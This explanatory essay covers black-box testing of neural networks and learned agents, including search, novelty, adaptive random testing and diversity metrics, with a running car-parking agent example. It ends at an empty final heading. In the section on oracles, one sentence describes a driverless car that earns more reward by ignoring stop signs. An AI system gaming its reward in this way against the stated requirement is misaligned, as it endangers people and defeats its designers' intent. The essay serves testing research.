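# Black-box testing of neural networks and learned agents by search and diversity: how failures are found, and whether they occur in use

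## What is tested, and what counts as a failure

In black-box testing, the tester supplies inputs to a piece of software and looks at the outputs without reading the code. For a neural network, the tester looks for inputs that make the network fail, without inspecting its weights (the numbers set by training) or its activations (the values its units compute for a given input). Most of the work uses search or diversity, and many tools combine them. Search methods score each test by how close it came to a failure and use the score to choose the next test. Diversity methods choose tests that differ from one another as much as possible. It is harder to establish how much an engineer can learn from a failure found this way about the system in daily operation.

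### A classifier, and an agent that parks a car

The system under test is usually either a classifier or an agent. A classifier takes a single input, such as a photograph, and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "dog", so each test consists of one input. Its last layer typically gives every label a confidence score between 0 and 1 (the softmax score), and the classifier returns the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's weights until its labels mostly match the labels people gave to a large set of examples.

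At each step, a reinforcement learning agent receives a state, which describes its situation, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that is high when things go well. The agent's policy, π: S → A, maps states to actions, and in deep reinforcement learning a neural network computes it. An episode is a run from an initial state to a state where no further action is possible. During training, the agent tries different actions and adjusts its policy to increase the expected total reward per episode. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) points out that testing an agent is harder than testing a classifier because the result depends on many linked decisions and on an environment that may itself behave randomly.

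A good running example is the car-parking agent tested in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023). The agent controls throttle and steering in a simulated car park with 20 spots. At every step it loses reward in proportion to its distance from the goal spot. It gains a fixed bonus for reaching the spot and takes a large penalty for hitting a parked car. The episode ends when the car stands in the goal spot with the right heading, hits another car, or runs out of time.

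Before an episode can start, somebody has to fix the starting conditions. These are the test case, which for an agent also goes by the name of configuration:

- the goal spot, from 1 to 20
- the car's heading, from 0.0 up to (but not including) 1.0, which would be a full turn
- the spots that other cars occupy
- the car's starting position, within 10 units of the centre in one direction and 5 in the other.

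One configuration in the paper puts the car at the centre with heading 0.0, the goal at spot 20 and parked cars in spots 3, 5, 6, 8 and 13. The configuration is encoded as 24 numbers, including one for each of the 20 spots to mark it as occupied or free. The tester controls only this starting configuration, and the agent and the simulator determine everything that happens afterwards.

### Why nobody can test everything

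Even without varying the car's starting pose, there are about 10.5 million layouts, since there are 20 choices of goal and 2^19 ways to fill the other 19 spots. At ten seconds a run, trying each layout once would take more than three years, and the car's starting position and heading also vary continuously. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a recent tool evaluated on the same parking task, mentions even longer simulator runs, lasting tens of seconds. Images have far more possible variations. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades can take about 10^1888 forms, nearly all of them noise.

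Biagiola and Tonella describe random sampling as the usual practice, but a well-trained agent seldom fails, so random tests can easily miss its failures. When Xu and colleagues re-ran logged configurations with the finished parking agent, it failed on 1.4% of them. At that rate, 50 random tests would find no failures about half the time, and a developer could easily mistake that result for proof that the agent is safe.

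In conventional software, code coverage partly solves the same problem. It measures the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests have executed, and a test can reveal a bug in a line only if it runs that line. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) explains that testers also assume that inputs which exercise the same code either all fail or all pass, so testing one of them is enough.

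Neither point applies to a neural network. The code of a typical network multiplies and adds numbers in much the same way for every input. The network uses its weights to tell a dog from a cat, and no programmer wrote those weights. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that one randomly picked input reached 100% code coverage for most of the networks they tested. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) calls code coverage "seldom a demanding criterion" for learned models. Researchers have proposed substitutes such as neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that a test set activates, but measuring it requires access to the network's internals.

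### Failures, faults and the oracle

Dependability engineers have long distinguished failures from faults. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. The failure results from an error, which is a part of the system's state that has gone wrong. A fault is the error's "adjudged or hypothesized cause", and it can stay dormant for a long time before some input activates it. Engineers can often trace a failure in ordinary software to a particular line of code, but a neural network has no such line.

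Here, a failure is one run in which the system violates its requirement, such as one misread digit or one scraped car. A fault is the underlying weakness that causes a group of similar failures. Suppose the parking agent cannot turn the car round in a tight space. A hundred configurations that start with the car facing the wrong way between two parked cars might then produce a hundred failures from that one fault, and the developer would learn almost nothing new from the hundredth.

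Nobody can observe a fault in a network directly, so researchers estimate faults by grouping failures. Aghababaeyan and colleagues studied a small network for handwritten digits that misread 8,055 of its training images and 1,215 of 10,000 test images. They used a second network to describe each misread image's visual features, added the true label and the wrong one, and grouped similar cases with a clustering algorithm. This produced 85 clusters, which they count as 85 faults. They acknowledge that this is an approximation, and different clustering settings could give a different number.

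Papers use the word "fault" loosely. Zolfagharian and colleagues first define a fault as a problem in the policy, which matches the usage above. They also call any single episode that reaches a forbidden state a "functional fault", so a count of functional faults is a count of failures.

Whatever decides that a run has failed is the oracle. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a compact definition. Running test case x under policy π produces a trajectory, the record of all states, actions and rewards, written exec(x, π). A criterion TC turns a trajectory into 0 for a pass or 1 for a failure, and the oracle is the two steps combined:

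O(x, π) = TC(exec(x, π)) ∈ {0, 1}

For the parking agent, TC returns 1 if the car hits something or has not parked by the time limit. A person chose this rule, and someone else might also have counted it as a failure if the car came within about 10 cm of a neighbouring car.

An agent's reward can be a poor guide to what counts as a failure, because the agent may earn more by breaking a requirement. Zolfagharian and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that earns a higher reward by ignoring stop signs and arriving sooner. The reward can also carry too little information to guide a search. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) notes that all successful tests end with the same reward in Cart Pole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart. That reward therefore can't distinguish a near miss from a comfortable pass.

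With a classifier, the oracle is the correct label. A newly generated image has no human label, so most image generators start from a labelled image, change it a little and assume that the label still holds. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, checked this assumption with human judges and found that it sometimes fails.

Some tests can find failures without labels. Pei and colleagues run several networks built for the same task on the same input; if one self-driving network steers left where the others steer right, at least one of them is probably wrong. Metamorphic testing compares a single system's outputs before and after a change to its input. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, describe a tool that adds rain or snow to a road scene and checks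 whether a driving network's output stays the same. Both methods detect only inconsistency, so they miss mistakes that all the networks share or that one network makes in the same way in sunshine and in rain.

### How much a black-box tester sees

"Black-box" can mean quite different amounts of access depending on the author, and some tools that don't use the weights still need a lot of other information.

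| Access to | For an image classifier | For the parking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | The images | The configurations |
| Final outputs | The predicted label | The path driven, and whether the car parked |
| Scores behind the outputs | The confidence score of every label | The network's estimate of how good an action is |
| Training records | Training images and their labels | Configurations and outcomes of the practice episodes |

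Aghababaeyan and colleagues use the strictest definition of black-box. Their diversity measures use only the inputs. They avoid running the network because, they say, running a large network on a large unlabelled collection takes a lot of computation, and the outputs of an inaccurate network are a poor guide. Riccio and Tonella also count generators that read the softmax scores as black-box. A tester who can only use a service that returns a label, without scores, could not use those generators.

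Some methods also need training records. Zolfagharian and colleagues call a method "data-box" if it needs the training data but not the network's internals. They classify their own tool this way, although it also groups states by the agent's Q-values, which are its estimates of the future reward from each action. Biagiola and Tonella use the configurations and outcomes logged while the agent was learning to train a surrogate, a model that predicts with little computation whether a configuration will fail. Xu and colleagues also use the logged observations, actions and rewards of every step. A company that trained its own agent may have all these records, but a customer who bought the finished agent probably has none, and so can't assume that the success rates of log-based tools will apply to their own testing.

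### Picking tests from a pool, or making new ones

Selection picks the few inputs worth labelling from an existing collection, such as a large set of unlabelled photographs. Because the photographs are real, there is no doubt about whether the inputs are realistic, but selection cannot reveal a weakness that none of them triggers.

Riccio and Tonella sort generators of new test images by what they alter. Some change pixels directly, for instance by darkening an image or covering part of it, and tend to stay close to the original. Others alter the compact code from which a generative model produces an image. These can move further from the original, but the quality of the images depends on the model. A few edit a structured description of the image, such as the curves that make up a handwritten digit, which works where a good description of the domain exists.

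Generating tests is easier when the system under test is an agent, because the tester only has to change some of the 24 numbers and run the simulator again. Biagiola and Tonella imagine a configuration that defeated the parking agent early in training but that the agent has since learned to handle. Turning the car to face away from the goal, by changing its heading from 0.0 to 0.5, might defeat the agent again. Xu and colleagues combine the two approaches in one set-up, where they generate 3,000 random configurations, rank them with a surrogate and run only the 50 that look most likely to fail.

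### Three questions to ask of a reported failure

Whether a wrong output counts as a failure depends partly on whether the input is valid. A conventional square-root function can reject a negative number, but a network accepts any input of the right shape. Given a photograph of a car, an animal classifier will still answer with an animal, and it would be odd to blame it. Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a human can confidently give it a label from the task's list. A valid input can be unrealistic, such as a digitally altered image of a dog that looks absurd but is still plainly a dog. Dola (2021) found in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* that three published techniques all generated significant numbers of invalid inputs, which inflated the coverage figures. For the parking agent, the developers wrote validity rules, such as no parked car in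 the goal spot, to guarantee that the task is solvable. If the rules allow a layout with no room to manoeuvre, the agent is blamed for failing an impossible task.

A failure found once may not recur. When Xu and colleagues re-ran 4,547 logged parking configurations with the finished agent, 71 of the 132 logged failures passed, and 20 configurations that had passed now failed. One reason is that the agent had kept learning after the log entries were made. Another is that agents act partly at random during training to explore, so a logged crash may have been bad luck. The environment or the system itself can also behave randomly after training. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* makes a random key part of the test case, so that the same test always gives the same run. This makes a failure repeatable, but it doesn't show how often the same starting state would lead the agent to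 fail under other keys. ISTQB's *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026), a standard course for professional software testers, warns that a single wrong answer from a non-deterministic system cannot reflect its overall correctness, and calls for enough tests to support a statistical statement.

Riccio and Tonella doubt that most pixel-level changes would occur in use unless the camera malfunctioned, and consider them more relevant to security, where an attacker might make such changes on purpose. Realistic tests raise a different problem, because the search is designed to find failures. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, 50 random configurations exposed an average of 0.5 new failures of the parking agent (1%), while 50 from their best search exposed an average of 14.5 (29%). The higher rate mostly reflects how good the search is. The lower rate depends on how the simulator's random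 generator fills the spots and places the car, which may not resemble any real car park. Estimating the system's failure rate in service requires its operational profile, the probability distribution of the situations it meets. For a physical car, the estimate must also account for the reality gap between the simulator and the road.

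## Theory: why feedback and variety should help

Random testing wastes information because it ignores the results of earlier runs, which usually show more than whether the agent passed or failed. If the parking agent clears a neighbouring car by 5 cm, a slightly different start might end in a collision, so search methods try variations of that start. If the agent has parked comfortably from ten similar starts, it will probably park well from an eleventh, so diversity methods try starts that differ from those already tested.

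### Breeding harder tests

*Automated Support for Unit Test Generation* (2021), a tutorial, treats the choice of test inputs as a search problem. If a tester can measure progress towards a goal with a fitness function, an optimisation algorithm can choose the inputs. A simple fitness function for the parking agent is the smallest gap between its car and any other car during the episode. A gap of zero means a collision, so the search tries to make the gap smaller.

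Testers often use a genetic algorithm for this, which imitates breeding. On the parking agent it would go as follows.

1. Draw a population of, say, 40 random valid configurations.
2. Run each one in the simulator and record its fitness, here the smallest gap.
3. Select parents from the population, favouring those with small gaps.
4. Cross pairs of parents, so that each child takes some of its 24 numbers from one parent and the rest from the other.
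5. Mutate the children by changing a number or two at random, for example by turning the heading from 0.50 to 0.52 or moving a parked car from spot 13 to spot 14.
6. Put the children in place of the weaker configurations and go back to step 2.

Suppose one parent has heading 0.0, goal spot 20 and parked cars in spots 3, 5, 6, 8 and 13, and the other has heading 0.5, goal spot 7 and parked cars in spots 2 and 15. A child might inherit the parked cars of the first and the heading and goal of the second. If the numbers run in order along the row, the agent has to turn round and park between the cars in spots 6 and 8, a combination that neither parent had. Crossover can also put a parked car in the goal spot, in which case the algorithm has to discard or repair the child.

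Search-based testing takes many simulator runs. To test an industrial valet-parking system, Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, used a population of 40 over 50 generations, which makes 2,000 runs, or five and a half hours at ten seconds each. Biagiola and Tonella avoid most of the simulator runs by estimating fitness with a surrogate model.

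The method works only if fitness improves on the way to a failure. If every passing test has the same score, as with the reward in Cart Pole, selection can't favour one over another and the algorithm searches at random. A fitness function can also steer the search towards one kind of failure and away from another. Minimising the smallest gap between the car and an obstacle favours collisions, but an agent that hesitates in the middle of an empty car park until time runs out has also failed, and its gap is large.

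### Two scores at once

A tester may care about speed as well as distance. Combining the two into one score would require deciding how to weight kilometres per hour against centimetres. Pareto optimisation avoids that decision by comparing tests on each score separately. One test dominates another if it is better on at least one score and no worse on the rest.

For example, the parking agent might pass another car at 10 cm and 1 km/h in one episode (A), at 40 cm and 8 km/h in a second (B), and at 50 cm and 5 km/h in a third (C). B dominates C because it is both closer and faster. Neither A nor B dominates the other. If these were the only possible tests, A and B would make up the Pareto set, the tests that no other test dominates. Their pairs of scores would form the Pareto front.

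NSGA-II, the best-known algorithm of this kind, is a genetic algorithm with a different selection step. It first selects the tests that no other test in the population dominates, and among tests of equal rank it selects those with few close neighbours on the front. This second criterion adds some variety, but only in the scores. Two configurations with very different layouts can have the same scores, and NSGA-II does nothing to keep both.

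### Rewarding difference

*Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing* (2021) distinguishes search-based testing, which aims to optimise, from exploratory testing, which aims to discover. Novelty search uses optimisation for discovery. It keeps an archive of the tests found so far, scores each candidate by its distance from the archive rather than by a conventional fitness function, and breeds from the most distant candidates. In the version Sorokin and colleagues describe, a candidate enters the archive only if its distance from its nearest neighbour there exceeds a threshold.

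Defining the distance between tests is awkward for the parking agent. Plain subtraction would nearly ignore the heading, because goal spots 1 and 20 differ by 19, while a car facing forwards and one facing backwards differ by only 0.5. It would also give headings 0.99 and 0.01 a difference of 0.98, although they point almost the same way. The threshold also needs care. For valet parking, Sorokin and colleagues set it to 0.29, the smallest distance between failing tests, which a tester facing a new system would not know.

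Novelty search alone may fill its archive with odd configurations that the agent handles easily, so several tools combine it with a fitness function. DeepJanus (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) extends NSGA-II with a score for distance from the archive. It also replaces some of the dominated tests with new ones in every generation, to keep the population from filling with near-copies.

MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015), combines quality and variety differently. The tester picks a few features that describe a test and divides their ranges into a grid. Each cell stores the best test found so far with those features, its "elite". For the parking agent, the features might be the number of parked cars, from 0 to 19, and the angle the car has to turn through, divided into eight ranges, which gives 160 cells. The algorithm mutates a copy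 of a random elite, runs the new test and looks up its cell. If the cell is empty, or its elite left a larger gap, the algorithm stores the new test there.

Each test is therefore compared only with tests of the same kind. A collision in a crowded car park cannot replace a near miss in an empty one, and the tester gets a map of which combinations of features bring the agent close to a collision. DeepHyperion, a generator of test images, adapts the idea to neural networks. Mouret (2018) points out in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that MAP-Elites needs a great many fitness evaluations. Ten runs for each of the 160 cells make 1,600, and a third feature with ten ranges would raise that to 16,000. The map also covers only the features that somebody thought to include.

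Elaborate search may not be the best way to fill such a grid. Feldt and Poulding, in *Searching for test data with feature diversity* (2017), compared ten methods of generating text strings that varied in length and in number of digits. Hill climbing, which repeatedly moves to a better neighbour, did well, but methods that resampled at random reached similar coverage.

### Failures come in regions

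The case for variety depends on how failing inputs are distributed among all possible inputs. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes this distribution by its failure rate, which is the share of all inputs that fail, and its failure pattern, which is the shape and position of the areas they occupy. Failing inputs can form a compact block, a long strip or scattered points.

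In numerical programs, failing inputs usually seem to form blocks or strips. *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2009) collects the evidence. White and Cohen explained one cause in 1980. If a program has a wrong condition, such as "less than 10" instead of "less than 12", every input between the two values takes the wrong path. In 1993 Bishop examined control functions for nuclear reactors and found that almost every fault produced failures in one connected region.

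If failures cluster, passes do too, so a test close to one that passed will probably pass as well, and a tester with a limited number of runs should look elsewhere. None of these early studies concerned neural networks, however. Connected failure regions are plausible for the parking agent, since changing the car's starting angle by one degree will rarely turn a failure into a success. But an episode is a long chain of decisions, and a small difference at the start can grow along the way, so the regions may have irregular edges or holes.

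Adaptive random testing is a simple way to apply this argument. It starts with one random test. To choose each later test, the algorithm draws a few random candidates, measures the distance from each to the nearest test already run, runs the candidate with the largest distance, and discards the rest. Suppose the tester varies only the heading and has already run tests at 0.10 and 0.60. Candidates at 0.15, 0.33 and 0.70 are 0.05, 0.23 and 0.10 from the nearest of these tests, so the next test uses 0.33.

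Chen and colleagues report a comparison of adaptive random testing with random testing on 12 numerical programs with deliberately inserted errors. In most cases, adaptive random testing needed 30–50% fewer tests to reach the first failure. Later variants spread the tests in other ways, such as drawing exclusion zones around old tests or dividing the input space, but they all levelled off at an improvement of around 50%.

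For non-numeric inputs, Chen and colleagues replace geometric distance with a measure meant to reflect how likely two inputs are to fail together. They describe inputs by categories in which a difference should trigger different computation, then count the categories in which two inputs differ. In their example of an object-recognition program, a large light-red sphere and a large deep-blue sphere differ only in colour, so their distance is 1. If the categories are poorly chosen, the method works no better than random testing and takes longer.

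### The limit on spreading

The 50% is no accident. Chen and Merkel proved in *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness* (2008) that no amount of ingenuity in spreading tests can do much better. The result holds under these conditions:

- The failing inputs form a connected region, and the tester knows its size, shape and orientation. The result extends to several such regions.
- The tester knows nothing about where the region lies and so treats every location as equally likely.
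- The measure of success is the F-measure, the average number of tests up to and including the first failure.
- The comparison is with random testing that draws every input with equal probability and may draw the same one twice.

Under these conditions, no strategy can have an F-measure below half that of random testing. A real tester knows less than the first condition allows, so the limit applies to adaptive random testing too.

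Suppose that only the heading matters and that the parking agent fails for all headings in some arc covering 1% of the full turn. This failure rate is roughly the rate at which random configurations exposed new failures of the agent. Each random test has a 1 in 100 chance of landing in the arc, so the first failure takes 1/0.01 = 100 tests on average. A careful tester tries the headings 0.00, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99, as fractions of a full turn. Exactly one of these 100 headings falls inside the arc, wherever it lies. The tester doesn't know which, so the failure is equally likely to come at any test from 1 to 100, and finding it takes (1 + 100)/2 = 50.5 tests on average.

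No order or spacing can improve on this, because each test checks only 1% of the arc's possible locations. After n tests, a tester who never checks the same location twice has found the failure with probability n/100. For a random tester, whose tests can overlap, the probability is 1 − 0.99^n.

| Tests run | Failure found by random testing | Failure found by perfect spreading |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 10% |
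| 50 | 39.5% | 50% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 100% |

Spreading out ten tests gains almost nothing over choosing them at random, because ten random tests hardly overlap. Spreading tests out helps only when the tester can run enough of them to cover much of the space.

The F-measure also varies widely from one attempt to the next. Chen, Kuo and Merkel show in *On the statistical properties of the F-measure* that it follows a geometric distribution under random testing. At a failure rate of 1%, its standard deviation is about 99.5, nearly as large as its mean of 100. Merkel therefore warns in a doctoral thesis, *Analysis and enhancements of adaptive random testing*, that accurate comparisons need very large samples. With ten repetitions, the average for random testing could easily be 70 or 130.

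The limit applies only when the tester doesn't know where failures are likely to be. A tester who knows that the agent struggles when it starts facing away from the goal can try those headings first. Records of earlier failures can provide similar knowledge, and so can a fitness function, since a gap of 5 cm suggests that a failure is close by.

### What spreading costs

Fewer tests do not always mean less time. *Adaptive random testing* (Arcuri and Briand, 2011) reports on nearly ten trillion test cases run on 3,727 programs with automatically introduced faults. Arcuri and Briand conclude that the distance calculations make adaptive random testing highly inefficient even on trivial problems. On a small program that classifies triangles, random testing found failures within a few milliseconds, while adaptive random testing took prohibitively long. With a small, fixed number of tests, adaptive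 random testing was only slightly more likely than random testing to find a failure, which is consistent with the first row of the table. They also criticize earlier studies for relying on simulations or on programs with unreasonably high failure rates.

The algorithm is slow because it compares every candidate with every earlier test. With ten candidates per test, 100 tests take about 50,000 distance calculations. If one input in a million fails, even perfect spreading needs about 500,000 tests on average, which take more than a trillion calculations.

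Bertrand Meyer, whose group had developed a version of the method for object-oriented programs, concedes much of this in *Testing insights* (2011). In his group's experiments, the method found the first failure with fewer tests than random testing but took 1.6 times as long on average. He agrees that testing methods should be judged by the number of faults they find per unit of time, but he rejects the evidence from artificial faults because nobody has shown that they resemble the mistakes programmers make. That objection also applies to the original 12-program experiment, which favoured the method.

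*A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2015) concludes that random testing beats a systematic method on average if the systematic method takes long enough over each test. Spreading tests out can at most halve the number needed, so it saves time only if choosing a test takes less time, roughly, than running it.

This objection doesn't matter for the parking agent, because a hundred runs take about 17 minutes, while a computer can calculate 50,000 distances between lists of 24 numbers in a second or less. It matters more for a small image classifier that answers in a millisecond, unless a person has to label each image, since labelling then takes the most time. Researchers have also reduced the computation needed to choose tests. Barus, Chen and colleagues, in *A Cost-Effective Random Testing Method for Programs with Non-Numeric Inputs*,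 aim to do this for non-numeric inputs, and *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023) looks for an approximate nearest neighbour instead of the exact one.

### Searching for the worst can miss the rest

Feedback can beat the limit on spreading, but Sorokin and colleagues argue that it has a drawback. They examine how well Pareto-based search covers the whole set of failing inputs. Their argument assumes that the search optimises several numerical scores by Pareto dominance, and that the failing scores fill a region with as many dimensions as there are scores. A rule such as "closer than half a metre and faster than 1 m/s" meets the second assumption because it marks out an area on a graph of distance against speed.

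The Pareto front is only the edge of the set of attainable scores. With two scores, the failures occupy an area, while the front is at most a line. Similarly, with three inputs, the failing tests fill a volume, while the Pareto set is at most a surface, provided that no input or score merely duplicates another. A search that converges on the front therefore ends up with the closest and fastest encounters and leaves most of the milder failures unexplored.

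This argument is not a complete proof. Any finite search produces only individual points, and it may pass through much of the failing region on its way to the front. Experiments are needed to measure how much of the region a search covers in practice.

For valet parking, Sorokin and colleagues simulated a pedestrian who steps out from behind an obstacle and crosses the car's path. The inputs were the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and when the pedestrian starts to walk. They scored each run on the car's speed when the two were closest and on the distance between them, weighted so that a pedestrian in front of the car counts as more dangerous. To locate the failures, they ran a grid of 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 tests. Then they gave each method 2,000 runs, repeated this ten times, and measured the average distance from each failing grid point to the nearest failure the method had found. A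 low value means good coverage. They counted failures from every generation of the search, not just the last.

The share of grid points that failed ranged from 0.4% under the strictest of three definitions of failure to 3.6% under the loosest. In the table, the failure counts come from one run of each method, and the distances are averages over ten runs.

| Method | Failures, loosest rule | Distance, loosest rule | Failures, strictest rule | Distance, strictest rule |
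|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II | 429 | 0.231 | 111 | 0.438 |
| NSGA-II with archive and fresh tests | 137 | 0.153 | 69 | 0.313 |
| OMOPSO (Pareto search by a swarm of moving candidates) | 57 | 0.106 | 5 | 0.451 |
| Random | 89 | 0.073 | 10 | 0.272 |

Under the loosest rule, NSGA-II found almost five times as many failures as random testing but covered the failing region far worse, because its failures lay close together. Adding an archive and fresh tests, as in DeepJanus, closed about half the coverage gap across the experiments, but the search never covered more of the region than random testing did. Under the strictest rule, the difference between NSGA-II and random testing was no longer statistically significant.

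The other system classified handwritten digits, and the search looked for misclassifications by bending the strokes of a "5" and making it fainter. Random testing covered this system's failures better under all three definitions. Across both systems, random testing was significantly better than NSGA-II or OMOPSO in 11 of 12 comparisons.

NSGA-II did reach the first valet-parking failure sooner, on average in iteration 1.5 against 5 under the loosest rule and 3.4 against 10 under the strictest. It is also good at finding Pareto fronts, the task it was designed for. *TESTNAV* (2026) uses a similar algorithm to look for combinations of image changes that most damage a network's performance while staying closest to the original. In one comparison, the algorithm scored 0.704 for how completely and how early it recovered the Pareto front, against 0.510 for random search and 0.557 for greedy search.

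These experiments do not establish that random testing is generally better. Failures were fairly common in them (18% to 27% of the grid points failed for the digits), and the valet-parking system had only three inputs. Random testing's advantage shrank as failures became rarer, and a method that finds no failures covers none of them. The parking agent, with 24 inputs and a budget of 50 runs, is close to that situation. Earlier studies of driving systems also disagree. Sorokin and colleagues cite one by Humeniuk and colleagues, in which random tests were more varied than those of NSGA-II, and one by Ebadi and colleagues, in which a genetic algorithm found more varied failures.

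### What to expect from the experiments

Xu and colleagues' best search found 29 times as many new failures of the parking agent as random testing did. Spreading out the tests could not plausibly produce a gain nearly that large by itself, even allowing that Chen and Merkel's limit applies to the first failure and not the total. Most of the gain must come from information about where the failures lie, which the surrogate got from the training logs. Without logs or a fitness function that registers near misses, a tester can expect to halve the number of runs at best.

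A high failure count is also weak evidence of many faults. The 429 valet-parking failures came from a narrow part of the failing region, and Sorokin and colleagues did not investigate how many distinct causes they had. Their coverage measure cannot show the number of causes, because distant configurations may fail for the same reason and neighbouring ones for different reasons.

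## Studies on labelled image sets: does variety go with faults?

Researchers can use large sets of labelled images to check whether variety helps in testing neural networks. Because the labels give the correct answers, they can run a network on every image, list all its failures, and see whether varied selections of images catch more of the underlying faults than less varied ones.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues did this with four image sets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (greyscale images of clothes), Cifar-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles) and SVHN (house numbers from Google Street View). They tested six combinations of these sets with five network designs, and the networks' accuracies were between 83% and 88%.

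### Measuring the variety of a set

A pixel-by-pixel comparison would treat a digit and the same digit moved slightly to the left as very different. The study instead describes each image with VGG-16, a network trained on more than 14 million labelled photographs, and uses the activations of one of its late layers as features. VGG-16 is not the system under test, so the method is still black-box. Each image becomes a row of numbers, and a set S of images becomes a matrix V with one row per image. The geometric diversity of the set is

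G(S) = det(V Vᵀ)

This determinant is the squared volume of the slanted box whose edges are the rows of V. For two images whose vectors have length 1, V Vᵀ has 1s on its diagonal and c, the cosine of the angle between the vectors, elsewhere, so G = 1 − c². G is 0.19 for two similar images with a cosine of 0.9, and 0.99 for two dissimilar ones with a cosine of 0.1.

One pair of duplicate images flattens the box and gives the whole set a score of zero, however varied the rest is, so duplicates are deleted first. A set with more images than features also scores zero, because some of its vectors must be combinations of others. For larger sets, the paper suggests taking the features from a different layer of VGG-16 that has enough of them.

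Scores also can't be compared between sets of different sizes. A single vector of length 1 scores 1, and adding a very different second vector of length 1 lowers the score to 0.99. The study's vectors don't have length 1, so an extra image can raise or lower the score. So a tester can use geometric diversity to choose between two sets of 100 images, but not to decide whether 100 images are enough.

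The study tried two other metrics. The first combines the standard deviations of each feature across the set into one number. It can wrongly score a set of two tight groups that lie far apart above a set whose images all differ. The second, normalized compression distance, depends on how much a file-compression program can shrink the data by compressing the items together.

One study compared the metrics on sets of 100 images from a single class, replacing some of the images with images from other classes, one class at a time. Geometric diversity rose at every step, and standard deviation rose with a few dips. Compression distance barely changed, averaging between 0.9895 and 0.9913, and took about an hour per set to compute, so the study dropped it.

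### Counting faults

The authors estimated faults by clustering the misread images, using their VGG-16 features and their true and wrong labels. They compressed these descriptions into fewer dimensions, then used an algorithm that finds dense groups and sets isolated points aside. They tried more than 500 settings for each combination and kept those that gave the most compact and best-separated clusters, which produced 85 to 187 faults per combination. The isolated images, 3% to 9% of the failures in the test sets, did not count towards any fault, so the method misses rare faults.

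The images in a compact cluster need not all fail for the same reason, so the study also included a retraining experiment. If they do, training the network on some of them should lead it to classify the others correctly. The experiment used the ten largest clusters from each of the two Cifar-10 networks. For each cluster, the network was retrained on its original data plus 85% of the cluster, then tested on the remaining 15%.

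The 12-layer network now classified 67% of these held-out images correctly, compared with 28% of the images in the other large clusters. For ResNet20, the figures were 69% and 30%. All of these images had previously been misclassified.

The same extra training evidently helps with the images in a cluster. This doesn't show that the mistakes have a common cause, because images in a cluster also tend to share both their true label and the wrong label the network gave them. Extra training on cats misread as dogs would probably help with other such cats, whatever the reason for each mistake. A stricter test would compare the clusters with random groups of images that share both labels. The experiment also provides no evidence about the many smaller clusters.

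### The correlations

For each combination, the authors drew 60 random sets at each of five sizes from 100 to 1,000 images. They counted the faults each set revealed and computed Spearman's rank correlation between the sets' fault counts and their diversity. The coefficient is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. They did the same for seven white-box coverage criteria, which use the network's activations. They therefore tested each measure for correlation 30 times.

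| Measure | What raises it | Significant positive correlations (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | Image features that span a larger volume | 30 |
| Standard deviation | Image features that vary more around their mean | 10 |
| k-multisection neuron coverage | Reaching more parts of the range each unit showed in training | 5 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | More units that rank among the most active in their layer | 4 |
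| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | A wider range of likely and unlikely activation patterns | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | More units activated above a threshold | 2 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | More units pushed outside their training range | 2 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | More units pushed above their training range | 2 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | A wider range of distances from the training activations | 0 |

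The coverage criteria produced 18 significant positive correlations out of 210, when chance alone would produce about five. Geometric diversity correlated with faults far more consistently, but only modestly. In four of the six combinations, the coefficients lie between 0.25 and 0.39, so diversity accounts for roughly 6% to 15% of the variation in the fault rankings. The authors expected moderate values because their fault counts are approximate.

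In preliminary experiments that they don't report in detail, neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the plain number of misread images. They consider that number misleading, since many misread images may have the same cause. Without that correlation, though, the case for diversity depends on the clusters.

The clusters are also the most doubtful part of the study, because it uses VGG-16 features both to measure diversity and to define faults. If a set's images are spread widely through the feature space, its misread images will probably be spread out too and fall into more clusters. Some correlation between diversity and faults could therefore appear even if the clusters were unrelated to the causes of the errors.

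The authors also checked whether the correlation might only reflect how the image set as a whole is arranged. They clustered the entire test set, including the correctly read images, and counted how many of these clusters were represented in each random set. In the two combinations they examined, this count had no significant positive correlation with the number of faults (coefficients ranged from −0.27 to 0.17). They conclude that there is no confounding factor.

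That conclusion seems too strong. The check uses a count of clusters, while geometric diversity measures volume. If clustering the whole test set mainly recovered its ten classes, nearly every set of 100 images would include all ten, and the count would vary too little to show a correlation. A more direct check would be to measure diversity with one feature network and cluster the failures with another. Until someone does that, it is unclear how much of the correlation comes from using the same features for both.

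### Coverage and its critics

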